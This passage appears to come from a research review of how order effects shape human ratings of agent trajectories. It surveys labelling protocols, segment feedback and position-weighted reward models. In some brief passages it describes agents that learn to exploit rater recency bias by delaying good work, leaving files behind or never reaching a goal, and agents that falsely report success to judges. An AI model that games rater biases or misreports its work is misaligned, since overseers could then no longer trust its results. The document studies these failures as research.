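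For each group, the researchers checked how well the target model predicted the choices. They also learned a reward function from the choices and counted how often an agent that followed it drove almost perfectly, meaning that it closed more than 90 per cent of the gap between random and ideal driving.

In the first experiment, participants saw each clip's partial return or regret beside it while they chose between clips. Nobody told them to use this statistic, but their choices became more consistent with it. The experiment was only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate the statistic would already have the reward function and wouldn't need labels.

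In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate one of the two statistics, partial return or regret, then practised on 18 pairs of clips, with feedback on 12 of them. The third experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the partial return group chose the path with "better immediate outcomes" and the regret group chose the one that "reflects better decision-making".

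The researchers repeated the training experiment with a new game for the labelling, and repeated the question experiment with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. With such chance events, regret measures only the quality of the decisions, so they added a third target, change in expected return, which also includes good and bad luck. The question for this target was "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

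| Change to the protocol | Target | People (changed / control) | Choices closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic displayed | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Statistic displayed | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
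| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| Different question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Different question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Different question, with chance | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| Different question, with chance | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the statistic and training people clearly affected their choices, while changing the question had small effects. The question about which path to start with significantly moved choices towards regret, which was not its target. The results in the last column are less certain than those in the column before it, because the researchers judged the learned rewards by comparing graphs and did not test the differences statistically.

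Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised the order of the clips in each pair and did not measure order effects. The clips had at most three actions, so raters had almost no chance to forget the beginning. Their results show that a protocol can change the rule people use to judge a trajectory, but no one has tested whether it can also stop them from overweighting the last steps of a long run. Rottman and Zhang's participants gave recent events extra weight even when asked for an average over all 24 days, so asking a better question may not be enough to prevent this.

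### When training people fails or backfires

People trained on regret in the delivery game did not apply it when they labelled clips from a new spaceship game. Their choices fitted the regret model no better than the control group's. People trained on partial return did apply what they had learned to the new game.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired participants. On a seven-point scale, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the partial-return group. The regret group also rated their skill with the statistic lower (4.6 compared with 6.0), but they agreed more with the rule they had learned (6.6 compared with 4.8), so they probably weren't rejecting it.

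The fatigue explanation is plausible but unproven. A score of 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. The researchers note that the control group's choices were already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since untrained people already seem to do something similar. This is a reason not to give raters of agent runs a complicated formula for weighting early and late steps, especially if they label many kinds of task.

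Training people on partial return caused a different problem. Their choices matched the target model well, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed worse than the control group's. The researchers attribute this to a known weakness of partial return, under which different reward functions can explain the same choices. Knox and colleagues give the example of a game in which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding 2 points to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both totals rise by the same amount. But the agent now gains a point for every step and does best by never reaching the goal.

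If a developer splits trajectories into chunks, compares only segments of equal length, and models the choices with partial return, they can't tell from the labels whether a longer run is worse than a shorter one. Seventy-two of the 500 pairs in the training experiment included a clip that could end early, which gives some information about this. A separate label for efficiency would address the problem more directly for agent runs.

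The small size of the training and question experiments is another reason for caution. The statistical tests compared individual choices, about 500 per group in the training experiment, but only ten people made them. Choices by the same person are not independent, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Training also came with a new question, such as which path had the highest "score so far", so the experiment can't separate the effect of the lessons from that of the wording.

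The researchers replaced participants who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended in a collision with a sheep. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from both the control group and the partial-return group, but 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the people who remained in each group may have differed in more than their training. In the question experiment, they removed 33 of 60 people.

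Participants who learned a statistic also needed about twice as long as those who didn't, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. The extra cost of training might be modest for a large labelling project, since people could train once and then label for weeks. But each participant labelled only 50 pairs, so it is unknown whether the effect would last that long.

### Why researchers began with very short clips

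The usual way of learning rewards from people is to have them compare short clips. This avoids most order effects within a run, though its designers chose it to save time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and asked which was better. Raters took three to five seconds per pair on average. The experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of labelling, with 700 comparisons for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games. Christiano and colleagues estimated that comparing whole trajectories, as some earlier researchers had done, would take about ten times as much human time per label.

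Christiano and colleagues explain in a footnote that using an unweighted sum of rewards treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen. This assumption is mild for a two-second clip but much stronger for an eighty-step coding run.

Christiano and colleagues also contrast their method with TAMER, an earlier method in which people rate an agent while watching it act. TAMER shows that such ratings can train an agent, but the comparison is about the kinds of task each method can handle, and neither study tested order effects.

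Labels from people worked about as well as simulated labels on most tasks, and sometimes better. In the driving game Enduro, agents have trouble learning to overtake by random exploration, but human raters rewarded any progress towards passing another car. The agent trained on their labels did better than agents trained on simulated ones. It helped that people looked beyond the points scored within the clip, as Knox and colleagues' regret model would predict.

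In another game, Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge.

### What a short clip leaves out

Raters of a short clip must guess what will happen after it ends. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a car heading for a brick wall at high speed. One clip stops just before the crash, so it contains no penalty. Another shows a car that scrapes the wall as it escapes and loses some points. The first clip has the higher partial return, but a human viewer can see the wall and will probably prefer the second.

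Someone reading ten steps of a coding log often can't see enough to judge whether a step was useful. Suppose the agent in the online-shop task backs up the order database at step 5. At step 60 an update goes wrong, and the agent uses the backup to undo the damage. A rater who sees only steps 1 to 10 may think the backup wasted a step, since the task was to add a button. Someone shown only steps 60 to 70 will reward the quick recovery without knowing that it depended on the agent's decision at step 5.

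A reward model trained on these two labels would learn that restoring data is good, but it might learn nothing about making backups, or even learn to avoid them. A label on the whole run handles this case better because it gives the backup some credit along with everything else the agent did. Over many runs, the reward model could learn that runs with backups turn out well. Chunking helps labellers remember early steps, but it can also lead them to judge those steps apart from the later events that make them valuable.

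Showing raters a short summary of what followed would restore the connection between a segment and later events, but it would also reveal how the run ended, which could affect every segment label. As a compromise, raters could judge the segment first, then read what followed and say whether it changes their answer. Comparing the two answers would show how often context matters, although nobody seems to have tried this on agent runs.

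### Thumbs up for each segment, or a score

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) examined mathematically how many equal segments a developer should divide each run into. The rater either gives each segment a thumbs up or a thumbs down (binary feedback) or reports its total reward with some random error (summed feedback). The raters in the experiments were simulated, and the theory assumes that feedback depends only on the true rewards inside the segment.

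With binary feedback, the chance of a thumbs up is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the segment's total reward. When x is large, this chance is so close to 1 that increasing x further barely changes it. Suppose each good step is worth 0.5 and each bad step −0.5. An eighty-step run with five bad steps at the end totals 35, and a flawless one totals 40. Both are almost certain to get a thumbs up, so they will almost always get the same label. If the developer labels ten-step segments instead, the last segment of the flawed run totals 0 and gets a thumbs up half the time, while a flawless segment totals 5 and gets a thumbs up 99 per cent of the time.

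Du and colleagues prove that this problem grows exponentially with segment length. The reward an agent misses while learning includes a factor of e^(Hr/2m), where H is the number of steps in a run, r the largest possible reward for a step, and m the number of segments. In their simulations H was 100 and r was 0.5, so the factor is about 72 billion for one segment and 3.5 for twenty. The reward the agents missed fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

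With summed feedback, the number of segments made little difference. More segments give the developer more figures, but this is roughly offset because each figure covers fewer steps and so contributes less to an estimate of the whole run's value.

A human score from 1 to 5 falls between the two kinds of feedback. It contains more information than a thumbs up, but if a rater gives 5 to any mostly good run, the score won't distinguish a good run from a flawless one. Chunking should therefore help most with pass-or-fail labels and least with detailed scores.

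Twenty segments also need twenty times as many labels per run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to tasks with far more possible situations and finds the same contrast. Its lower limit on the total loss over K runs is proportional to √(Km) × e^(Hr/2m). If actual losses followed this formula and the developer had a fixed number of labels, the average loss per run would be proportional to m × e^(Hr/2m), which is smallest when m equals Hr/2. In Du and colleagues' simulation, that would mean 25 segments of four steps each. Using 10 or 100 segments instead would about double the loss. This calculation is only a rough guide, since a developer rarely knows r.

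Liu and colleagues also considered placing segment boundaries according to what happens in the run, but found that equal segments gave the best guarantee. This result may not apply directly to human raters, because the position of a break changed people's ratings in Ariely and Zauberman's experiments. A simulated rater judges a segment equally well wherever it begins, but a person may need to see a deletion and its repair together.

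Du and colleagues say that people can evaluate segments, such as a car passing through a junction or parking, more easily than whole trajectories, but they did not test this with people. Their simulated raters weigh every step equally and always know its true value, so they have no order effect for chunking to reduce and would never mistake the database backup for a wasted step. The theory's argument for chunking is therefore separate from order effects and would hold even if raters had perfect memories.

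### Marking decisive steps and giving reasons

Raters can also say why they prefer a run, which requires some of the same attention as a checklist. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), human raters made 350 comparisons between clips of a simulated off-road robot. Each time, they picked the better clip and tagged it with one or more reasons, such as a shorter path or a safer distance from obstacles. The reward model then learned to predict both the choice and the reasons.

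Three annotators later compared the resulting robots without knowing how each had been trained. When the learned reward had a small influence on the robot, they preferred the robot trained with reasons in 65 per cent of comparisons and the robot trained on choices alone in 33 per cent. With a larger influence, the figures were 67 and 23 per cent.

However, Nayak and colleagues did at least as well without extra labelling. They trained another reward model on choices alone, but penalised it for large rewards and for sudden differences between neighbouring steps. Annotators preferred the robot trained with this model in 68 per cent of comparisons in the first setting and 82 per cent in the second. With reasons added, the figures were 67 and 80 per cent. So the reasons improved on the simplest method, but did not make annotators prefer the robot more often once the rewards were smoothed.

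The study did not examine order effects, and a tag such as "safer distance" doesn't show which part of the run the rater had in mind. Raters could also choose a run because of its ending and then find a reason that fits. Asking for reasons before the choice might prevent this, but the reasons people consider first can also influence their judgement, as with Chung's accountants.

Step marks give more information about position. In *Tell my why* (2024), the rater picks the better of two clips and marks the steps that decided the choice. The developer then trains the reward model so that the steps with the most influence on its output match the marked ones. If a rater rejects the coding run that ends badly and marks only the steps that broke the tests, the reward model should penalize the 75 sound steps before them less.

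The researchers tested this only with simulated raters. One program chose between clips using the true rewards, and another marked the steps that most influenced an already trained agent. With 700 comparisons and error-free raters, the marks improved average results for all three simulated robots, but the improvement was clear for only one, a hopping robot. The robots eventually reached the same level with or without the marks, so the benefit was faster learning. The researchers accept that marking steps takes more mental effort than choosing a clip, but argue that people might need to label fewer clips.

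Human marks may be less reliable than simulated ones because a rater who has forgotten the start of a long run will probably mark steps near its end. Training on those marks would strengthen the order effect. Requiring raters to mark at least one step in each part of the run would make them look back, but it would also make them mark unimportant steps in parts where nothing decisive happened.

The marks could still help detect order effects. A developer could insert the glance at the password file at step 5 in some copies of a run and at step 75 in others, then count how often raters mark it. If they mark it less often at step 5, they probably missed or forgot it. If they mark it equally often at both steps but penalise it less at step 5, they noticed it and gave it less weight, so a tool that helps them find early steps will not solve the problem.

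## Preference models that weight steps by position

Developers can use position weights to correct for order effects when fitting the reward model, without changing the labelling protocol. However, they often can't tell from ordinary labels whether an event mattered to raters because of what it was or when it happened.

### Adding a weight to each step

The corrected model is the partial-return model with the reward of each step t multiplied by a weight w(t):

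P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ w(t)[r_A(t) − r_B(t)])

Here r_A(t) and r_B(t) are the rewards of step t in each run, Σ sums over all steps, and logistic(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If every weight is 1, the formula is the partial-return model. Doubling every weight and halving every reward would leave the formula's predictions unchanged, so the developer fixes the scale by making the weights add up to the number of steps.

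In the example below, run A starts with a serious mistake but ends well, like the early-break coding run. Run B goes smoothly until its last step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in run A | −3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reward in run B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A minus B | −4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Weight, doubling at each step | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.13 | 4 |
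| Weighted difference | −1.07 | 0 | 0 | 6.40 | 5.33 |

With equal weights, the difference is −1 and the rater picks run A with a probability of about 0.27. If the weights double at each step and the rater's step values stay the same, the difference is 5.33 and the probability rises to about 0.995.

Estimating a separate weight for each step of an eighty-step run would add 79 unknowns, so a curve with a single unknown is more practical. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses w(t) = γ^(H−t), where H is the number of steps and γ is at most 1. A γ above 1 would describe primacy, because earlier steps would get more weight. When γ is 0.9, the weight halves with every 6.6 steps further from the end, and the last ten steps of a fifty-step clip carry 65 per cent of the total weight.

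*B-Pref*, a benchmark for reward-learning methods, uses its weights to simulate a rater. Lee and colleagues chose the value of 0.9 themselves, and the methods they tested still fitted the unweighted formula to this rater's labels. They suggest that future methods could improve by approximating the rater's irrationality. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) still uses the same kind of weights to make simulated labels less reliable, and treats equal weights as correct.

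Even a rough recency curve might help. *Human irrationality* (2021) examines how well a robot can infer what people want from the way they act. If the robot assumes that biased people make only random errors, it can draw worse conclusions than if it had ignored their behaviour. Assuming the right type of bias led to significantly better conclusions, even when the model of that bias was approximate. People rating runs may differ from people acting, but the recency curve is also an approximate model of a bias.

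### Dropping the weights or keeping them

Once the developer has the weights, they must decide whether to use them when training the agent. A developer who regards the weights as rater error drops them and uses the rewards alone. Run B is worth 2 and run A is worth 1, so training favours behaviour like run B's. A developer who regards the weights as part of what the rater values keeps them. Run A is worth 5.07 and run B is worth −0.27, so training favours behaviour like run A's. With the weights kept, gaining one more point at step 4 makes up for almost eight points of damage at step 1.

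Keeping the weights also affects when an agent stops. Suppose an agent finishes the download button at step 4, which is worth 5 points, and could spend a fifth step deleting its temporary files, which is worth 0.5. All its other steps are worth 0. With the doubling weights, stopping at step 4 gives a weighted total of 10.7. Deleting the files lowers the total to 7.7, because step 4 is no longer the last step and so gets less weight. The agent therefore learns to leave the files behind, although raters would rather it removed them.

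Fitting the unweighted formula to biased labels doesn't avoid the choice, because the bias ends up in the rewards. If raters followed the doubling weights and each event always occurred at the same step, the last step of run A would get a reward of 4.27 instead of 2, and the trained agent would behave as if the developer had kept the weights.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, ask in a footnote whether a reward model should keep the biases of the people who label its data, but leave the question open. In one of their examples, an agent learns to plan holidays from customers' star ratings. If it keeps the customers' peak-end bias, it may spend more of the budget on a few key moments, and customers may remember the holiday more fondly. That is defensible because the customers who rate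 the holiday are also the ones who remember it. But an annotator who rates a coding run for a shop is not the shop's owner, and the owner gains nothing if the last few steps leave the annotator with a pleasant impression.

Dropping the weights can go wrong too. People's choices depend partly on where a clip leaves the agent, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* showed, so a heavy fitted weight on the last steps may include a sensible concern for the outcome. One way to protect that concern is to give the outcome its own term:

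P(A preferred to B) = logistic(Σ w(t)[r_A(t) − r_B(t)] + v[E_A − E_B])

E_A and E_B are separate ratings of each run's final result, and v is the weight given to that result. The developer can then drop w and keep v.

### When labels cannot separate weight from reward

The labels only reveal the product of an event's weight and its reward. Suppose that in a set of coding runs, agents delete files only at the start and break tests only at the end. The labels show that a deletion lowers a run's total in the formula by 1 and that broken tests lower it by 4. At least two explanations fit:

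| Explanation | Weight at the start | Reward for a deletion | Weight at the end | Reward for broken tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters weight both positions equally | 1 | −1 | 1 | −4 |
| Raters overweight the end | 0.4 | −2.5 | 1.6 | −2.5 |

In both rows the products are −1 and −4, so the two explanations predict the same choices for every pair of runs. But they lead to different agents once the developer drops the position weights. Under equal weighting, an agent would risk three deletions to avoid breaking the tests once, while under the recency explanation it would treat the two faults as equally bad. Collecting more labels on the same kind of runs would give more precise estimates of the products but wouldn't help the developer choose between the rows.

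This is a special case of a more general result. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that we can't infer what a person wants from their behaviour without assuming something about how they turn wants into actions. Observing the person in many more tasks doesn't necessarily help, and preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough either.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found limited benefit in learning people's systematic biases from data, even with some of the true rewards available. Learning the biases with a neural network helped a little, but the network planned less accurately than an exact model with slightly wrong assumptions, and this loss outweighed the gain. A recency curve with one unknown parameter avoids the loss, though the developer has to assume that the curve has roughly the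 right shape.

Accuracy on new labels is a poor test of the result because the two explanations in the table would score equally well. Reward models can also go badly wrong even when they predict most labels correctly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot-arm tasks, using 52,326 simulated preferences for each. The models predicted between 93 and 98 per cent of unseen preferences correctly. Robots trained with these models succeeded in 10, 60 and 1 per cent of attempts, compared with 83, 99 and 97 per cent for robots trained on the true rewards.

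In one of these tasks, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. In nearly all the example runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to reward movement towards the back of the head, and the trained robot carried the spoon past the mouth. An event that always happens at the end of a run creates a similar gap in the data. Tien and colleagues stress the need for examples that cover more situations. For position weights, this means including runs where the same event happens at different points.

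### Data that can separate them

The most direct way to estimate the position weights is to use an event that can be placed at different steps, such as the glance at the password file. Raters compare a clean copy of a run with a copy that contains the glance at either step 5 or step 75. If the glance has the same reward at both steps, that reward cancels out when the developer divides the glance's effect on raters' preferences at one step by its effect at the other, leaving the ratio of the two weights.

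A ratio of 4 would support the recency row of the table, and a ratio of 1 would support equal weights. With a ratio of 2, the early and late weights would be 0.67 and 1.33, and the rewards would be −1.5 for a deletion and −3 for broken tests. An event that can happen early or late can therefore be used to estimate the reward for one that happens only at the end.

Suppose the glance lowers a run's total by 0.5 at step 5 and by 1.5 at step 75. An experiment would need about 86 comparisons for each position, or 172 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the two effects were 0.8 and 1.2, it would need about 1,000 in total. These figures assume independent choices, so a project should use many raters and avoid showing anyone the same run twice. At 160 steps per comparison, raters would have to read 27,520 steps even in the smaller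 experiment.

The method also assumes that raters apply the same position weights whether a step briefly views a file or breaks a shop. Hogarth and Einhorn's contrast rule predicts that they don't. Repeating the experiment with a mild fault and a serious one would test the assumption, but each fault would need another set of comparisons.

Developers can instead show raters randomly placed windows, which requires no edited runs. An eighty-step run contains 71 windows of ten steps, and any step from 10 to 71 appears once in each of the ten positions, so some raters see a fault at step 40 first and others see it last. But only one window in 71 starts with the fault, so a developer would need about 6,100 random windows, or 3,050 pairs, to get 86 that do. Fitting a single decay rate takes fewer windows because it uses all ten positions. A project that already collects labels on random clips can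 do this without extra labelling.

With random windows, the reward model must not receive a step's position in the window as an input, or it can learn the position weight as part of the reward. The result applies only to ten-step windows. Raters might weight ten steps almost equally and still neglect the beginning of an 80-step run.

A developer could instead have two groups label the same pairs under different protocols, such as with and without a filler task before the choice. For 1,000 pairs, this requires 1,000 extra labels. If the groups share the same values, any difference between their fitted totals must come from their weights. But the developer can't tell from this difference which group is closer to equal weighting. If broken tests subtract 4 points under one protocol and 2 under the other, raters may be overweighting the end in the first case or underweighting it in the second.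 To find out, the developer needs one protocol with known weights or an event that can be moved within the trajectory.

Comparing individual raters has the same limitation and requires more data from each person, since one rater may favour beginnings and another endings. Measuring the larger effect above separately for each of 20 raters would take 3,440 comparisons, and a rater who saw the glance that often would soon start looking for it.

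When luck affects how runs end, a preference model can learn the wrong step rewards even if raters judge accurately and weight every step equally. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, compare a safe choice that always earns zero reward with a gamble that succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends badly. The gamble succeeds more often in their small set of labelled pairs than its true odds would predict, so the usual model credits the gamble itself when only the outcome was good. Similarly, if most of the labelled runs in which an agent skipped its tests happened to end well, skipping tests would look like a good early step. Position weights can't correct this. The paper's proposed method makes each step's reward depend on what followed it, then averages over what usually follows.

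### Models that learn which steps matter

Several reward models give steps unequal importance according to their content. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces the plain sum of rewards with a weighted sum. It uses a transformer, a neural network whose attention mechanism sets how much each part of the input contributes to the output. A step's weight is the average attention it gets from all the steps in the clip, so the weight can depend on later events, while the step's reward depends only on events up to that point. Training adjusts the weights and rewards together until the weighted sums match people's choices.

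In a simulated maze, the weights rose sharply when a four-legged robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. Kim and colleagues trained robots using the rewards without the weights. A developer who regarded the weights as rater error would do the same, but Kim and colleagues did not give this reason, and they mention using the weights in training as a possible next step.

Early and colleagues use no separate weights. They treat a run as a bag of steps with a single score, a setup known as multiple-instance learning. Their network carries a memory from step to step, and each step's reward depends on that memory as well as on what the agent is doing. In a task called Timer, the agent loses a point for each step it spends in a treasure zone during the first 50 steps, and gains a point for each step it spends there afterwards. The network learned this rule from overall scores alone.

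A rater extremely biased towards late events could give the same scores in a game where the treasure never changed. Early and colleagues accept that the mathematics is the same whether the hidden information is in the environment or in the rater's mind. Their agents train on everything the network has learned, so they would also learn any behaviour that its biases reward. The best strategy in Timer is to stay away from the treasure until step 51, and an agent could similarly learn to delay its good work for raters with a strong recency bias.

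The other two methods get step importance from a source other than the labels. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) train a network to predict what will happen next in the environment and record the attention weight it gives each earlier step. The reward model is also trained to divide a run's total reward between the steps in proportion to those weights. If the total is 10 and a step has 30 per cent of the attention, its target reward is 3. The method, called Hindsight PRIOR, assumes that the steps most useful for prediction are also the ones people care about, and Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that this may not hold for every person.

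In an earlier version, Verma and Metcalf (2022), in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, also used a second network that predicted the rater's choice from both runs. They measured how much each step affected that network's prediction. This second measure could pick up a rater's position bias, but the experiment couldn't show whether it would, because the simulated rater had none.

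Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare each step with an expert's demonstration of the task. The closer a step is to an expert step, the more weight it gets in the preference formula. At the setting that worked best, a step at a distance of 3 from the nearest expert step gets about one thirty-sixth the weight of one at 0.5. This could be a drawback for coding agents. An expert would never delete the shop's configuration file, so the deletion would probably get very little weight, although raters are likely to react to it strongly.

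| Method | Source of step importance | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference Transformer (Kim and colleagues) | Attention, trained on the labels | Human, given by the researchers | Average maze score of 49, compared with 20 for an equal-weight model without memory |
| Multiple-instance model (Early and colleagues) | Memory, trained on overall scores | Simulated | In a task that requires finding a key first, an average squared error of 0.39, compared with 7.76 without memory |
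| Hindsight PRIOR (Verma and Metcalf) | Attention of a network that predicts future states | Simulated | Average score of 0.66 on robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.56 for the method it extends |
| Search-based weighting (Gao, Shi and colleagues) | Similarity to an expert demonstration | Simulated, plus a test with 200 human labels per task | With human labels, 56 per cent success at closing a box, compared with 19 for Preference Transformer |

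None of these results shows that raters give too much weight to any position. Hindsight PRIOR improved on its predecessor with simulated raters that weighted every step equally, so there was no order effect for it to correct. Preference Transformer also did well with labels from an equal-weight simulated rater. Its lead in the maze could come from its memory or its type of network rather than its weights. Kim and colleagues tested a memory-based alternative that weighted steps equally, which scored 24, but it used a different kind of network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

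Importance weights taken from outside the labels can't measure rater bias. If one group of raters noticed only beginnings and another only endings, an expert demonstration would still produce the same weights for both. The attention weights in Preference Transformer come from the labels, but they have the same identification problem as position weights. For a trajectory of two steps, weights of 0.2 and 0.8 with rewards of 5 and 2.5 give a weighted sum of 3. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 with rewards of 2 and 4 give the same sum, although the second step now has the higher reward. Gao, Shi and colleagues also found that Preference Transformer's weights were hard to interpret and that its learned rewards differed considerably from the true ones.

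A high attention weight may also be appropriate. For example, a robot that flips over has failed, so a rater is right to base the choice on that moment.

### Recent work and a test on existing data

A short search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that fits a recency, primacy or peak-end term to people's choices between trajectories. The nearest match is *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), which learns from the moments when people step in to correct a robot. One version assumes the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the person intervenes. Another, inspired by the peak-end rule, assumes it gets better up to some unknown moment and then declines. The algorithm alternates between estimating the peak's timing in each run and fitting values that agree with it. This shows when the behaviour was probably at its best, but not how much more that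 moment counted than the others in the person's judgement.

Other recent methods weight steps or tokens to improve training. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents on users' privacy preferences and gives extra weight to steps that reveal those preferences, such as refusing an app's request for permission. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) weights by position instead. It trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and gives the first tokens, or word fragments, more weight than later ones. This beat the unweighted method on several benchmarks. It uses these weights because language models write one token at a time, so the weights are not evidence that raters show primacy.

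Existing labels might be enough for a first estimate of raters' position weights. Kim and colleagues planned to release their human labels, and because they drew their clips at random from longer runs, similar events should appear at different positions. A researcher could fit the single-number recency curve to these labels and check whether it predicts held-out choices better than equal weights do.

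The answer might not apply to agent runs. The raters were robotics experts, and they made some sets of 500 choices in ten minutes or less, an average of at most 1.2 seconds per choice. Annotators who spend an hour on one coding run could weight positions very differently, or in a way that no smooth curve would fit.

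## How long agent runs are annotated in practice

People who label long agent runs for research usually read each run from start to finish, then answer questions about it. Papers that release such labels describe the procedure in an annotation section, along with how often raters agreed and sometimes how long the work took. These sections are good evidence of how much work labelling takes but weak evidence about order effects, because the teams did not compare protocols and none of the sections reports testing whether raters gave early or late steps too much weight.

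Four recent projects cover most of the range of current practice. For *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer-science students identified where failed agent runs went wrong. The agents were repairing software, planning trips and using websites. Sun and colleagues had six students decide whether agents had completed tasks on computers and phones. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate students marked every item on each task's checklist as a pass or a fail, for agents working across several desktop applications. For *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), three professional data scientists checked criticisms that language models had written about customer-service and data-analysis runs.

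The agreement column reports kappa and alpha, two statistics that correct for the agreement expected by chance. Both are 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than chance.

| Project | Runs | What raters did | Agreement | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,140, averaging 156 steps | Marked the step where the decisive error began | 40.3 per cent of pairs chose the same step | 30 to 40 minutes a run |
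| Sun and colleagues | 1,128, up to 100 steps | Replayed the run, gave a verdict and wrote down their reasons | 75 per cent of verdicts unanimous among three raters; alpha 0.80 | About 800 hours in total |
| Hu and colleagues | About 60 steps each | Marked checklist items and cited the supporting steps | Kappa 0.77 to 0.88 on whether the agent completed the task | – |
| Pisupati and colleagues | 225 | Judged each machine-written criticism | Alpha 0.78 on 15 runs | 20 to 30 minutes a run |

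Sun and colleagues' annotation time averaged 43 minutes per run, including three labels and two rounds of review, or at most 14 minutes per label. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,343 labels in their main stage, which at 30 to 40 minutes each is about 670 to 900 hours. Reading all their runs a second time in a different order would add 570 to 760 hours. Software tasks can take longer, and Pisupati and colleagues cite about two hours per run for one well-known set.

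### Finding where an error began

Zhang and colleagues' raters often disagreed by a wide margin. Among 310 pairs of labels for the same run, 38.1 per cent were more than 20 steps apart. Of the 185 pairs that differed, only 31 were within five steps. Many of the runs involved several agents with different roles. The median gap was 0 steps when two raters blamed the same role and 42 when they blamed different roles, so the raters seem to have had different explanations for why the run failed.

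An order effect could produce such differences. In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks corrected a separate budget mistake but kept the wrong hotel price. A rater who overweighted the last steps might blame the final check for missing the error, although the error began at step 73. In Hu and colleagues' failed runs, mistakes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60 per cent surfaced only at the final step.

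Zhang and colleagues' labelling rule works against recency. Raters mark the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired, and exclude later steps that only carry the error forward. Nobody knows how well the rule worked, because the reported gaps between raters give the distance between their chosen steps but not the direction. If one rater chose step 20 and another chose step 60, the 40-step gap doesn't show which of them was right.

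Comparing each rater's label with the final label, which two experts settled in disputed cases, would show whether raters' wrong answers tend to be too late in the run. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison for their automated method and found that its answers were 24 steps too late on average in a group of 41 runs. Doing the same for people would need no new labels, but it would have to account for random guesses being mostly late when the true step is early. It would also miss any bias that the experts shared.

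### Step-by-step replay and written reasons

Sun and colleagues' labelling website replays a run one step at a time, and raters must write down their reasoning as well as choose a verdict. The replay makes it harder to judge a run from its last screen. Writing down reasons may also reduce recency effects, as it did for auditors. But raters still read the run from start to finish and give a single verdict after the last step, so their verdicts could still have the order effects of an end-of-run rating.

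Another protocol is to label each step separately. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this and gives an example of what an overall verdict can miss. A team of agents had to identify a person from a chain of clues. It wasted eight rounds of searching on Charlie Chaplin and Marlon Brando before finding the right name. One agent then confirmed that this man was an actor, although its own reasoning had described him as a software engineer. The final answer was correct, so an overall verdict counts the run as a success. With step labels, the wasted searches count in full however early they happened. The drawback is the labour, which was 5 to 20 hours per task in *OSWorld-Pro*.

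Two of the projects also have rules that limit the influence of the agent's final message, which is the agent's own account of its work and often the last thing a rater reads. Sun and colleagues fail any answer that the agent did not obtain or verify in the environment, even if it is right. Hu and colleagues give no credit for a claim that appears only in the final message. Such rules seem sensible, since Sun and colleagues found that language models acting as judges often accept an agent's false report of success, though this finding may not apply to human raters.

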